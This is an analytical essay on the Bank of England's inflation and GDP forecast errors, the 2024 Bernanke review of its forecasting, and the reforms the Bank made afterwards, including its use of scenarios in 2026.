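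By the same method, wrong assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and fiscal policy account for most of the errors in the Bank's two-year GDP forecasts since mid-2021, even in the models it used at the time. The Bank therefore has a better case for attributing its GDP errors to its assumptions than it does for its later inflation errors.

### Errors caused by conventions

Some wrong assumptions are foreseeable, because the Bank sets some assumptions by convention, and a convention can require it to assume something that few people believe. The furlough errors came from one such convention, that the Government will do what it has announced. In February 2021 the scheme was due to close at the end of April, and a month later the Government extended it to the end of September. In a rerun, the extension would count as news about fiscal policy. But the closing date had already changed before,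 so the Bank could have allowed for another delay without any new information about the economy.

Kanngiesser and Willems also point out that this convention can make a forecast combine two incompatible assumptions about fiscal policy. If the MPC has to publish before the Government has responded to a large shock, its forecast assumes no fiscal response. But investors may already expect one, and the Bank takes its paths for interest rates and the exchange rate from market prices. The convention saves the Bank from guessing in public what ministers will do, but reviewers can learn little about the Bank's models from the errors that the convention causes.

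The recession forecast of November 2022 is less clear-cut. In August 2022, when gas prices were at record levels, the Bank assumed in its central forecast that they would stay high. The MPC also considered a scenario in which they fell as implied by the prices of futures, contracts that set a price now for later delivery. In November the Bank based its central forecast on futures prices instead. The Government had by then capped retail energy prices at a level based on the futures path, so keeping the old assumption would have made the forecast inconsistent.

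Both the August and the November forecasts predicted a prolonged fall in GDP that did not happen. The August error came partly from the convention of assuming that gas prices would stay high, which the Bank had dropped by November. The November error came partly from unexpected events and partly from faulty models. Wholesale gas prices fell even faster than futures had implied, and government support limited the fall in household incomes. Staff have also concluded that their earlier models overstated how much a rise in energy prices reduces economic activity, partly because households and firms could cut their energy use more easily than expected.

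The MPC may also have published some forecasts that it did not expect to come true. Kanngiesser and Willems note that in 2022 and 2023 its inflation forecasts for two and three years ahead were well below the 2% target. Because these forecasts used the interest rates that markets expected, the committee may have been signalling that those rates were too high. But in most cases it went on to raise Bank Rate above the path markets had expected. If a committee uses its forecast as a signal, some of the forecast's error is deliberate, and a better model would not remove it.

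### Using one forecast to explain errors in another

Rerunning a forecast requires the forecaster's models, which outsiders rarely have. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Blanchard, then head of the IMF's research department, and Leigh used only forecasts and outturns to test whether IMF forecasters had underestimated fiscal multipliers. A fiscal multiplier is how much output changes for each dollar of change in taxes or government spending. If the multiplier is 1, spending cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 1%.

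Many European governments announced large spending cuts and tax rises in 2010, amid fierce argument over how much harm these would do. Some policymakers claimed that greater confidence in public finances would offset most or all of it. Others expected unusually large multipliers because interest rates were already near zero, so central banks could not cut them to limit the harm, and because many households and firms could not borrow to keep up their spending when their incomes fell.

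Blanchard and Leigh estimated this regression:

growth forecast error = *a* + *b* × forecast fiscal consolidation + *u*

Fiscal consolidation means spending cuts and tax rises, measured here as a percentage of GDP. If the forecasters had used the right multipliers, their growth forecasts would already have allowed for the effect of planned consolidation, and *b* would be zero. For the IMF's April 2010 forecasts of growth in 26 European economies over 2010–11, the estimate of *b* was −1.095 (with a standard error of about 0.26) and the estimate of *a* was 0.775. Growth therefore tended to beat the forecast by about 0.8 percentage points in countries that planned no consolidation, and to fall short by about 2.5 points in those that planned consolidation worth 3% of GDP. Planned consolidation alone accounted for half of the variation in the errors. The natural interpretation is that the multipliers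 implicit in the forecasts were too low by about 1.

Critics argued that the result depended on a few extreme cases. According to the CPB, a Dutch economic research institute, the OECD suggested that it depended on including Greece and thought another explanation of the errors was more important. When Blanchard and Leigh left out Greece and Germany, which had the two largest changes in fiscal policy, the estimate shrank to −0.776. It remained statistically significant, but its standard error rose to about 0.35, so the true value could have been close to zero. Leaving out the five countries with IMF loan programmes, including Greece, gave a more precise estimate of −0.812. Greece therefore seems to have increased the estimated effect but not to fully explain it.

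A more difficult objection is that the governments that cut most may have been in the most trouble for other reasons. Blanchard and Leigh controlled for banks' credit risk, household debt, and the budget and current account balances at the start of the period, and the result held. But these controls don't account for problems that arose later, which might also have been worst in the countries that were cutting most.

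Blanchard and Leigh found no such pattern in 1997–2008, which suggests that forecasters' assumptions had worked well enough in normal times. They found a weaker pattern for 2011–12 and 2012–13, when the coefficients were mostly between −0.3 and −0.5. It may have weakened because forecasters learned from their mistake or because the true multipliers fell. Blanchard and Leigh warn that forecasters do not usually apply an explicit multiplier, so the size of the one implicit in their forecasts is partly a guess. They also warn that larger multipliers do not by themselves mean that governments should have avoided cuts.

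Kanngiesser and Willems applied the test to the Bank of England's forecasts over time, using two regressions:

inflation forecast error = *a* + *b* × forecast of *x* + *u*

outturn of *x* = *c* + *d* × forecast of *x* + *v*

Here *x* is a variable such as real wage growth, forecast two quarters ahead. The main result is the ratio *b*/*d*, which adjusts for forecasts of *x* that come only partly true. If *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5, each extra point of actual wage growth goes with 0.6 points of inflation that the Bank did not forecast. A positive ratio means that the Bank underestimated how much *x* raises inflation. Kanngiesser and Willems define errors as forecast minus outturn, the reverse of the definition used here.

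In forecasts since 2011, the Bank underestimated the effect of wage growth on inflation two and three years ahead (a positive ratio), which might help explain why inflation stayed high after 2022. The ratio for unemployment has the opposite sign. When the Bank forecast high unemployment, inflation two and three years ahead tended to be lower than it expected. The Bank may have underestimated how strongly unemployment restrains inflation, or it may have overestimated the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable and so failed to see how much spare capacity there was. The test cannot separate these explanations, and in the full sample from 1997 the result reverses.

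Kanngiesser and Willems measured interest rates using the yield on three-year government bonds, because Bank Rate was near its lower limit for much of the period. When yields were higher, inflation tended to turn out lower than the Bank had forecast at every horizon they tested, and unemployment tended to rise less than forecast three years ahead. They suggest that higher interest rates work partly by lowering people's expectations of inflation. The Bank has since changed one of its policy models so that interest rates affect GDP sooner. The inflation result makes the persistence of inflation after 2022 harder to explain, since interest rates were rising quickly at the time.

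### Taylor's objection

Taylor thinks it is unfair to treat errors in assumptions as forecasting failures. The Bank's forecasts are conditional on assumed paths for variables such as energy prices and interest rates. If those assumptions prove wrong, comparing the forecast with the outcome tests a claim the Bank did not make. Taylor says his students would object if he "graded this week's homework using last week's answer key". He thinks the Bank would have predicted much of the 2022–24 inflation if it had known future energy prices and other global factors, which markets did not know either.

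This is a reasonable defence of the gas price assumption in August 2021. It is weaker for the two points of inflation that came from the unexpectedly strong effect of export prices, because the Bank's standard models would not have predicted them even with the right inputs. It also treats the assumptions as given, although the Bank chooses them. In August 2022 the MPC considered both persistently high gas prices and the futures path, and the Bank based its central forecast on persistently high prices. Three months later it used the futures path. Reviewers can ask whether each choice was sensible given what the Bank knew at the time.

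Taylor's account implies that some errors in the Bank's assumptions were avoidable. He criticises the Bank for "outsourcing" its interest-rate assumption to financial markets. He says that market rates have predicted Bank Rate very poorly over the past 20 years, partly because they include compensation for risk. An assumed path that is too high pushes forecast inflation below 2% in the second and third years. To keep the forecast near the target, the Bank has in effect had to assume stronger demand than its model implies. Taylor thinks this helps explain why the Bank repeatedly revised its inflation forecasts down between February 2025 and February 2026, as the extra demand never came. He suggests that the Bank consider a model-based path like the one Sweden's central bank publishes.

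A shock explains a forecast error if forecasters could not reasonably have anticipated it and their existing models would have been about right with the actual inputs. One of Taylor's examples nearly meets both conditions. In February 2026 the Bank forecast inflation of 2.0% for April, but it was 2.8%. Energy prices had jumped in the meantime, and petrol and other energy that consumers buy directly account for most of the difference. Firms' higher energy costs explain a little more. Staff can largely calculate the direct part from the components of the price index, whereas the estimates for August 2021 depend heavily on models.

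A shock doesn't excuse forecasts that keep missing in the same direction after it has reversed, as the Bank's inflation forecasts did when energy prices fell. It also doesn't excuse another failure of an assumption that has often failed before. An error can come from a faulty assumption even if other forecasters made it too. Blanchard and Leigh found the same pattern in forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, with coefficients between −1.1 and −0.4 across all the forecasters they studied. These institutions probably all underestimated how much spending cuts would reduce growth, even though governments had announced the cuts in advance.

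## An outside reviewer: Bernanke at the Bank of England

Staff who trace a forecast error to its causes are often judging models that they or their colleagues built. In 2023 the Bank of England asked an outsider, Ben Bernanke, to examine how it made and used its forecasts. He had chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 but had never seen how another central bank worked from the inside.

### How the review worked

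Harriett Baldwin, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank, recalled in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that it had written to the chair of the Bank's Court to ask for an independent review because high inflation had lasted so long. The Court commissioned one in May 2023 and announced in July that Bernanke would lead it. It asked him to consider how the Bank should forecast, and use its forecasts, in times of large shocks and structural change. He could draw lessons from the past, but the Court did not want a review of past policy decisions.

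Bernanke, a research assistant and a team from the Bank's evaluation office held about 60 interviews with individuals and small groups. They spoke to every serving MPC member, some former members, senior staff, and the agents who gather information from businesses around the country. Outside the Bank, they interviewed journalists, investors, academics, trade union economists and other forecasters. They also held lunches with staff of all ranks and surveyed those whose teams contribute to the forecast.

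Bernanke and his assistant spent three weeks at the Bank before the interest-rate decision of 2 November 2023, watching staff build the forecast and debate it with the MPC. Only Bernanke was allowed to attend the meetings where the committee set rates. The Bank published his report on 12 April 2024.

Bernanke told the Treasury Committee that the Bank gave him whatever he asked for, but he did not ask for transcripts of earlier MPC meetings, which the Bank keeps private for eight years. He therefore saw the MPC at work in only one round, when inflation was already falling. To learn how it used forecasts in 2021 and 2022, he had to rely on interviews, public documents and case studies led by the Bank's evaluation office.

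### Comparison with other forecasters

Bernanke compared the Bank with the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. The table gives the RMSE, or typical size of a miss, in percentage points for inflation forecasts one year ahead. It omits the Federal Reserve, which times its forecasts differently.

| Central bank | 2015–19 | 2020 Q1–2021 Q1 | 2021 Q2–2023 Q3 |
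|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

In the years of high inflation, the Bank had the third-largest errors of the six, but the ranking is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Inflation peaked highest in Britain, Sweden and the euro area, whose central banks had the three largest errors. The Bank of Canada may have done better mainly because it had a smaller surge to predict. Definitions of inflation also differ between countries, and the last column covers only ten quarters of overlapping forecasts. Comparing each bank with its own past removes some of these problems. Between the first period and the last, the RMSE rose about sevenfold at the Bank of England and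 six- to eightfold at the ECB and the central banks of Canada and New Zealand.

Bernanke concluded that the Bank's record was generally "in the middle of the pack", but some of his figures put it lower. From the second quarter of 2021, its one-quarter-ahead unemployment forecasts had an RMSE of 1.05 percentage points, the largest of the four banks he could compare, and its one-quarter-ahead GDP forecasts ranked fifth of six. He warned that unemployment is perhaps the hardest variable to compare, because countries define it differently and supported workers in different ways during the pandemic.

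Private forecasters of the British economy are a fairer comparison because they predict the same figures at about the same time. Their average inflation forecast, compiled by the firm Consensus Economics, had an RMSE of 4.67 in the last period, against the Bank's 4.60. Over the whole of 2015–23, the two sets of one-year errors correlated at 0.97. At least on growth, the private forecasters were not just copying the Bank. In forecasts made in 2020 for growth in 2021, the Bank was at one point too optimistic by around 10 percentage points, while the private average was too pessimistic by about as much.

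### Whether a shared failure is an excuse

The comparison is good evidence that the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting inflation, but it cannot establish that the errors were unavoidable. The correlation could be close to 1 because the shocks were unforeseeable or because forecasters shared a mistaken view of how inflation works. Blanchard and Leigh had already found a shared mistake, about the effect of spending cuts, in the forecasts of several institutions.

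Bernanke mostly blamed global shocks and said that other central banks shared any faults of method. He was blunter with the Treasury Committee, telling MPs that central banks had made "a collective mistake" in expecting companies to work around supply shortages quickly. Because rate rises take time to work, policymakers had feared that a strong response would slow the economy after inflation had gone away. He accepted that 35 years without serious inflation might have influenced their thinking.

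He was still reluctant to call this groupthink, since people who look at the same evidence can reasonably reach the same wrong conclusion. He pointed out that investors with billions of dollars at stake in oil markets had not expected high prices to last either. This is good evidence that energy prices were hard to predict, but weaker evidence about supply chains or wages, which have no comparable market. Baldwin also objected to calling these lessons of hindsight, because people had raised clear concerns about inflation at the time. To weigh those warnings, one would need to know how often the same people had been wrong before.

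In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank, many of them former staff or MPC members. Jagjit Chadha of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research noted that Bank Rate had closely followed American rates, although the two economies had probably faced different shocks. He wondered whether the MPC had been unwilling to stand out from other central banks. If so, agreement among central banks is weaker evidence that each acted reasonably. But Bernanke found that the Bank started raising rates before the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the central banks of Canada and Sweden, which suggests it was not simply copying them.

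### What Bernanke found wrong

The most serious problems Bernanke found were in the tools staff used to make forecasts. The Bank had a database of several million series, but the software for using it was badly out of date. Finding a series or drawing a chart could take several steps and extra programs, and staff often had to move results between models by hand. This left them less time to improve the tools, so forecasts kept taking longer than they should have. Staff also had little time to run alternative scenarios or study past errors. He told the Treasury Committee that staff at the Federal Reserve would normally produce a dozen scenarios "without blinking an eye".

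The Bank had also neglected COMPASS, its main economic model. COMPASS is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the behaviour of the economy from the choices of individual households and firms. It has no detailed account of banking or energy, and tended to predict that the economy would return to normal too quickly. It also assumed that people always expect 2% inflation in the long run, which pulled its inflation forecasts back towards that target. Staff had stopped using it to estimate the effects of interest rates. They relied on other models and used COMPASS mainly to combine the results and make sure they added up.

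Another weakness was what Bernanke calls incrementalism, in which staff started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes for new data. This is usually sensible, because the economy seldom changes much in three months. But if the old forecast rests on a wrong idea of how the economy works, small changes do not correct it. Large revisions are also harder to make, because staff have to explain why last quarter's view was wrong as well as what has happened since.

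Judgement can hide the same kind of fault. Suppose a model predicts wage growth of 3% when wages are growing by 5%. The MPC adds two points by judgement, and the forecast looks reasonable. The next forecast starts with those two points already in it, so nobody needs to ask why the model was wrong. The adjustment may soon be too large if workers were only catching up with past price rises, or it may be too small if they have become better at winning pay rises. Bernanke considered judgement essential, but he thought a constant need for the same correction was a sign of a faulty model.

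Bernanke traced some of these problems to how the Bank used its staff. People in the forecasting teams had been in their current roles for only about three years on average, and many believed they had to change jobs to be promoted. In those teams, 45% of staff with doctorates said they spent substantial or moderate time on the forecast or related analysis, compared with 73% of staff without doctorates. Many of the economists with doctorates thought their careers depended more on academic publications.

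These faults do not explain why the Bank missed the rise in inflation. Private forecasters, using different models and software, made almost the same errors. Bernanke told the Treasury Committee that COMPASS would have reinforced the belief that inflation was temporary but was not the source of that belief, and that he doubted a better model would have been "of massive help". The reason to repair the tools is that staff could then detect errors sooner and show the MPC what would follow if its main assumptions were wrong.

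Bernanke also did not find out how the tools had got into this state. He told the Treasury Committee that he did not know exactly, but guessed that staff had been too busy with recent crises and that the Bank, now on its third main model, had struggled to settle on one. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* blames the Bank's management and its Court. In Aikman and Barwell's collection, the Oxford economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer ask what the Bank had been thinking if it needed "such basic advice on data management and model development".

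The crises can only be part of the answer, because two contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection remember similar problems from much earlier. Kate Barker was surprised that the unwieldy forecast process and the pressure on staff had persisted since she left the MPC in 2010. Shamik Dhar says that weak infrastructure and the limited role of staff with doctorates were already problems when he ran the forecast process 30 years ago. Aikman thinks such problems persist because outsiders inspect the Bank's forecasts closely but hardly ever examine how the Bank produces them. He suggests that the Treasury Committee appoint a panel of experts to do this regularly, with the power to request scenarios and ask the Bank to publish them.

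### A test for groupthink

Bernanke lists several safeguards against groupthink at the Bank, including the MPC's four external members, its public record of how each member voted, and the freedom of researchers to choose their own topics. He suggests testing whether these safeguards work by looking at the causes of forecast errors. If most errors come from unpredictable shocks, such as changes in energy prices, groupthink is probably not the problem. If they come from faults in models or judgements that the Bank persistently failed to correct, it may need to pay more attention to other points of view.

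This test is more informative than asking committee members whether they feel free to disagree, but it can be wrong in both directions. If a group shares a mistaken belief about energy prices or the length of a supply shortage, the test would classify the resulting error as bad luck. Faults can also persist because staff lack time to fix them, as Bernanke found, even when everyone knows about them and feels free to speak up.

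The Bank's later Forecast Evaluation Report gives a mixed result on this test, since wrong assumptions explained most of the two-year GDP errors but not most of the inflation errors. Even for inflation, the MPC had adjusted its forecasts for second-round effects, but by too little, which looks more like slow learning than a refusal to consider those effects.

In Aikman and Barwell's collection, Chadha proposes that staff produce and own the forecast that the MPC uses, because he argues that the committee becomes defensive about a forecast it owns. Barwell adds that staff who had to defend their own forecast would have more reason to challenge the committee's judgements. Several other contributors also support a staff forecast. Bernanke disagrees. He told the Treasury Committee that MPC members learned from questioning staff and debating the forecast over several weeks, and that their experience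 seemed to improve it. He said the Federal Reserve leaves its forecast to staff because its committee of about 19 people is too large and too scattered to take part.

Some people at the Bank described the forecast as a "joint product" with the policy decision. Bernanke saw some danger in this arrangement, because the description suggested to him that the committee might sometimes choose a policy first and then ask how to explain it. The forecast would then be a poor check on the decision, even if it proved accurate.

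### The twelve recommendations

Bernanke's recommendations fall into groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Numbers | What the Bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools | 1–4 | Modernise its data software, maintain its models, replace or overhaul COMPASS, and model wages, expectations, energy and supply more realistically |
| Better decisions | 5–7 | Study forecast errors regularly, make better use of specialist staff, and give the MPC alternative scenarios |
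| Clearer communication | 8–11 | Publish some scenarios, give less prominence to the central forecast, shorten the policy summary, and drop the fan charts |
| Order of work | 12 | Improve the tools first, with extra resources, and change policymaking and communication cautiously |

Recommendation 5 matters most for learning from mistakes. Staff would identify large forecast errors and their sources, concentrating on errors that wrong conditioning assumptions do not explain. They would then meet the MPC regularly to decide whether to change a model or a major assumption. The old process encouraged only small adjustments. Giles complains in Aikman and Barwell's collection that the Bank could do all of this in private, whereas the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, evaluates its forecasts in public. This is not quite fair to Bernanke, who also suggested under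 recommendation 11 that the Bank publish analyses of recent errors and of what it had done to correct them.

The recommendations on scenarios would change how the MPC makes decisions. A single forecast can show that inflation will be too high, but not how far the committee should raise rates. Bernanke draws on the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who argues that policymakers should forecast the results of each policy they are considering and choose the policy with the best ones. Bernanke suggests starting with at least one alternative path for interest rates and one or two scenarios for particular risks, such as an energy shock. Staff could add a scenario that changes one of the MPC's main assumptions about the economy when that would help. Ideally, interest rates in the risk scenarios would respond to events, because otherwise staff would overstate the damage.

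Scenarios with different interest rates are hard to model. Peter Westaway points out in Aikman and Barwell's collection that asset prices already reflect the rates that markets expect. Asset prices would therefore jump at the start of a scenario with different rates, and staff would have to model that jump too. Aikman doubts that the Bank's models are good enough to do this, and Ben Nabarro worries that MPC members could discuss a range of scenarios to avoid the main strategic questions.

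The proposal to drop the fan charts, which the Bank had published since February 1996, divided the contributors. To draw one, staff started from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those of 2020. The MPC could then widen or narrow the fan, or tilt it if members thought inflation was more likely to be above the central forecast than below it. Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these adjustments and told the Treasury Committee that they were basically "sheer guesswork". He thought a rigorous chart would require 50 or 100 scenarios, each with a probability. He preferred that the Bank publish its past errors and describe the risks in words.

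Barwell's objection is about setting policy. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, but there is a one in four chance of 6%. The average outcome is then 3%, and a committee with a 2% target should set tighter policy than the central forecast suggests. If the committee says only that risks are "to the upside", outsiders will not know how much tighter. Publishing a few scenarios will not tell them either, because the average also depends on how likely each scenario is. Dhar says he gives each scenario a probability in his own forecasting.

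Outsiders can check a fan chart's probabilities against many years of outturns, but Aikman, writing in the collection, sees no clear way to do the same for scenarios. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, adds that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of possibilities is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Bernanke is probably right that few members of the public looked at the charts. But guesswork in the probabilities is a reason to score them, since scoring can show whether the guesses are any good. Outsiders will find it harder to check a bank's judgement of risk if it stops publishing probabilities.

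### The interest rate path

Many contributors were most disappointed that Bernanke did not recommend publishing the Bank's own forecast of its policy rate. He found that basing the central forecast on market interest rates could force the committee to publish a forecast it did not believe. The market path was also out of date, because staff averaged prices over a period that normally ended a week before the policy meeting. Any surprise in the committee's decision could then move market rates again. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand avoid these problems by publishing their own policy rate forecasts. Their staff told Bernanke that markets treat these paths as forecasts, not promises.

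He nevertheless left the question for later. He told the Treasury Committee that the Bank's own rate path was "probably" the best solution, but "not a slam dunk". Nine members, four of them external, might struggle to agree on a path early enough for staff to use it in the forecast. Publishing a path would also reveal a lot to markets about future policy, which the committee may not want to do when it is very uncertain. He said he would be disappointed if the Bank did not seriously consider the idea within a couple of years.

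Better tools and regular error reviews would be useful with any interest rate assumption, so Giles goes too far when he thinks that, by Bernanke's own reasoning, this omission makes the report inconsequential. Barwell has a better argument in Aikman and Barwell's collection. He finds it hard to imagine the Bank publishing rate paths for scenarios it considers unlikely but not for the one it considers most likely. Adrian Pagan is more cautious, because people in Australia treated the central bank's suggested path as what would happen and made decisions based on it. To get around this problem, Coroneo proposes that staff be responsible for the forecast and use a rate path from their models that need not reflect the MPC's views.

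### Policy decisions outside the remit

Baldwin wanted to know whether Bernanke's recommendations, had they been in place, would have spared Britain the high inflation. This question most concerned the MPs who had asked for the review, but Bernanke could not answer it in his review. He told the Treasury Committee that only something close to a depression could have prevented significant inflation. His remit did not cover whether the MPC could have done better with what it knew, and he had no useful information about it.

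Some critics think this was the more important question. Chadha argues in Aikman and Barwell's collection that the Bank already had the tools it needed. Its own forecast in early 2021 showed strong growth in demand, he says, yet it did not tighten policy until December. He fears that the committee could use a project to build a new model to avoid responsibility for its errors. The editors quote an unnamed economist who similarly argues that judgements about the economy and about the Bank's bond purchases drove policy, and would have done so however the Bank had presented its forecasts.

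Bernanke agreed that there was a gap. He told the Treasury Committee that the Bank had commissioned three reviews of its forecasting since 2012 but lacked a review of its policy framework and how it carried out policy, of the kind other central banks had begun to hold. He thought a review every five or six years would be reasonable.

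## What the Bank of England changed after the review

The Bank published Bernanke's review on 12 April 2024 and committed that day to act on all twelve of his recommendations. By November 2026 it had changed much of what it publishes, but its staff had not finished rebuilding the models and data systems that Bernanke wanted fixed first.

### The plan

In its response, the Bank of England (2024) promised work on data and models, error evaluation, the forecasting process, the use of staff research, communications and the careers of specialist staff. The Bank had begun replacing its data software in early 2023, before the Court commissioned the review, so Bernanke's recommendations were not the only reason for the new system.

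In *Managing the present, shaping the future*, Clare Lombardelli (2024) set out the plan that November, a few months after she became deputy governor for monetary policy. She said it would take "years not months", partly because staff had about three million data series to move. She ruled out changes to the inflation target and the structure of the MPC, but left open whether the Bank should publish its own interest rate path. Bernanke had advised the Bank to improve its tools before its communications, and she expected some of the most visible changes to come near the end.

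The MPC had tried out scenarios in the same month. Staff simulated one economy in which inflation faded faster than in the published forecast and another in which it lasted longer. The committee considered what would happen if it set interest rates for one case and another occurred. The Bank's forecasting system was not designed to produce a central forecast and full scenarios together, so the simulations were crude and the Bank described them to the public only in words.

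The Bank has not said when it will finish the programme. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, its chief economist, Huw Pill (2025), said he was tempted to answer "never", because policymaking will always need to adapt. That is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether a programme without an end date is late. The Court approved the programme's business case only in December 2025, 20 months after the Bank accepted the recommendations, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Court of Directors Meeting, 9 December 2025* (2026).

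### A baseline that a majority finds reasonable

The forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement". The Bank never defined this phrase precisely, but according to its 2024 response, it meant more than a simple majority and often came close to consensus. In May 2025 the governor, Andrew Bailey, announced a lower standard. According to FXStreet's *Bailey speech* (2025), staff would propose a baseline, and a majority of the MPC would have to agree it was reasonable.

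This makes it less clear who is responsible for a forecast error. Up to four of the nine MPC members can now reject the baseline, and the other five need only find it reasonable, not the most likely outcome. If the baseline proves wrong, some members can fairly say that it was never their forecast. Staff propose it but, unlike MPC members, do not answer to Parliament for their judgements. In June 2026, Taylor still described the forecast as not fully a staff forecast and thought a clean separation of responsibilities was some way off.

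The Bank has also attached conditions to the baseline. The baseline in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February described how a majority of the MPC expected the economy to develop if neither persistent inflation nor weak demand became a significant problem. If inflation then stays high, the Bank can say that one of the risks materialised without admitting that the baseline was wrong.

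Near-consensus among the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee can conceal real disagreement. Since November 2025 each member has had space in the minutes to explain their own views, a change announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025). This makes members more accountable for their votes. Evaluators would benefit more if members also said how much their own inflation forecasts differed from the baseline.

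### Scenarios without a central forecast

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April, which followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East, contained three scenarios and no central forecast:

| Scenario | Oil price per barrel | Second-round effects on wages and prices | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | None | Peaks a little above 3.5%, ends a little below 2% |
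| B | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Modest | Peaks a little above 3.5%, ends close to 2% |
| C | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 | Strong and persistent | Peaks above 6%, ends at about 2.5% |

According to Taylor, the only recent precedent was in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when the Bank replaced its central forecast with a single "illustrative scenario". That scenario was still the MPC's best guess, so it could be used in much the same way as a central forecast. None of the three paths in April 2026 was the committee's or the staff's best guess.

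The Bank's reason was that nobody could know how long the war would disrupt energy supplies, and it thought futures prices might understate the disruption. Dhami and colleagues had already argued that relying on a single projection is riskier in an unstable economy. Judging by later revisions, a central forecast published in April would probably have been out of date within months. In June, Taylor reported that inflation was likely to peak at about 3.25%, half a point lower than the Bank had projected in April. By November the Bank expected about 5% by the middle of 2027.

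Taylor nevertheless thinks the Bank needs a central forecast, even if it stops publishing one. Staff build each scenario by changing something in a baseline, so a mistake in the baseline carries over into the scenarios. He also warns that if the Bank offers no central view, markets and commentators will supply their own. His speech included the path the Bank would traditionally have published, which he called Scenario T. It lay between Scenarios A and B, and assumed that energy prices would follow futures prices and that second-round effects would have their usual strength.

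Taylor also objected to the choice of scenarios. Energy prices and second-round effects both increase from scenario A to scenario C, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes to inflation. He therefore showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. This is more informative, though few members of the public will want to study nine inflation forecasts.

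Uncertainty is a good reason to publish scenarios but a weaker one to withhold the central forecast, since the Bank can publish both. It did so in November 2025, when it gave a single expected path for inflation alongside scenarios. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July again had a central projection, with two scenarios. So far, the April report's lack of a central forecast looks like an exception for an unusual shock.

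### Progress on the recommendations

The Bank changed its communications sooner than Lombardelli had expected. In November 2025, *Opening Remarks* (Bailey, 2025) presented a shorter policy summary and detailed scenarios that each illustrated how interest rates might respond. The table shows the Bank's progress by November 2026, based mostly on evidence from its own officials.

| Recommendation | Status | Source |
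|---|---|---|
| Modernise data software | Under way | Lombardelli |
| Replace or overhaul COMPASS | Updated, not replaced | Taylor |
| Study forecast errors regularly | Started, with a first report in January 2026 | Bank of England |
| Make better use of specialist staff | Recruitment announced in 2024, no visible result yet | Lombardelli |
| Give the MPC scenarios and publish some | Done | Bailey |
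| Give the central forecast less prominence | Done | Dhami and colleagues |
| Shorten the policy summary | Done | Bailey |
| Drop the fan charts | Partly done: kept for now, without the MPC's judgement | Dhami and colleagues |
| Improve tools before communications | Largely not followed | Taylor |

COMPASS is still staff's main model for medium-term analysis. In 2024 the Bank was considering both redeveloping COMPASS and building a new semi-structural model, which relies less on economic theory and more on patterns in the data. Staff have since updated COMPASS, and Taylor praised them for rebuilding their models from first principles. But in June 2026 he was still urging the Bank to develop the semi-structural model and a further version of COMPASS with a better account of the labour market.

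The slow work on tools limits what the Bank can do with scenarios. According to MNI's *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios*, the economist Michael McMahon said the Bank's creaking forecasting architecture made it hard to produce scenarios that differ substantially from one another. Taylor expects the largest gains only after the Bank finishes the less visible work on models, data and assumptions.

### The 2012 and 2015 reviews

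The Bank also adopted scenarios after an earlier outside review, by David Stockton in 2012. It introduced alternative forecasts alongside the central one, but Lombardelli lists only two reports that contained them. The February 2015 report included a scenario with lower oil prices, and the May 2015 report included one with faster growth in the labour supply. Her next examples date from late 2021 and 2022, and Bernanke had to recommend scenarios again in 2024. The latest attempt has already lasted longer, with scenarios in every quarterly report from November 2025 to July 2026.

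The Bank's evaluation office pointed out in 2015 that the Bank tended to overpredict unemployment. That finding had even less effect, and the Bank was still overpredicting unemployment in 2022–25. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February includes a box on the lessons of the first Forecast Evaluation Report, which at least brings them into the policy process. If the regular error reviews that Bernanke recommended work, the bias in the unemployment forecasts should shrink over the next few years.

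### How to score a scenario

With a central forecast, evaluators have one number to compare with the outturn. The Bank's first evaluation included every quarter, so staff apparently evaluated the May 2020 scenario as a central forecast. For April 2026, they have three paths and no official guidance on which to compare with the outturn.

Judging the Bank by whichever scenario turned out closest would make it look more accurate than it was. Suppose inflation peaks at 5%. Scenario B would have been too low by nearly 1.5 points and Scenario C too high by more than 1 point. The Bank could truthfully say that its scenarios covered the outcome, but the range is so wide that this would be weak evidence of skill. Lombardelli wants future evaluations to check whether scenarios captured the main risks that the baseline missed. This is useful to know, but a bank can easily pass the test by publishing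 extreme scenarios.

Evaluators can still score a small part of the April report, the staff forecast of 3.3% inflation in the third quarter of 2026. They could also score Scenario T, but this would test a forecast the MPC did not publish.

Evaluators have to treat each scenario as a conditional claim that inflation will follow a certain path if energy prices and second-round effects follow theirs. Bank staff can rerun the scenario with actual energy prices, as they do with old forecasts. Outsiders don't have the models, so they need simpler claims they can check. For example, the Bank could say that if oil averages more than $110 a barrel over the next year, inflation will be between 5% and 7% at the end of that year. If oil averaged less than that, evaluators would not score the claim.

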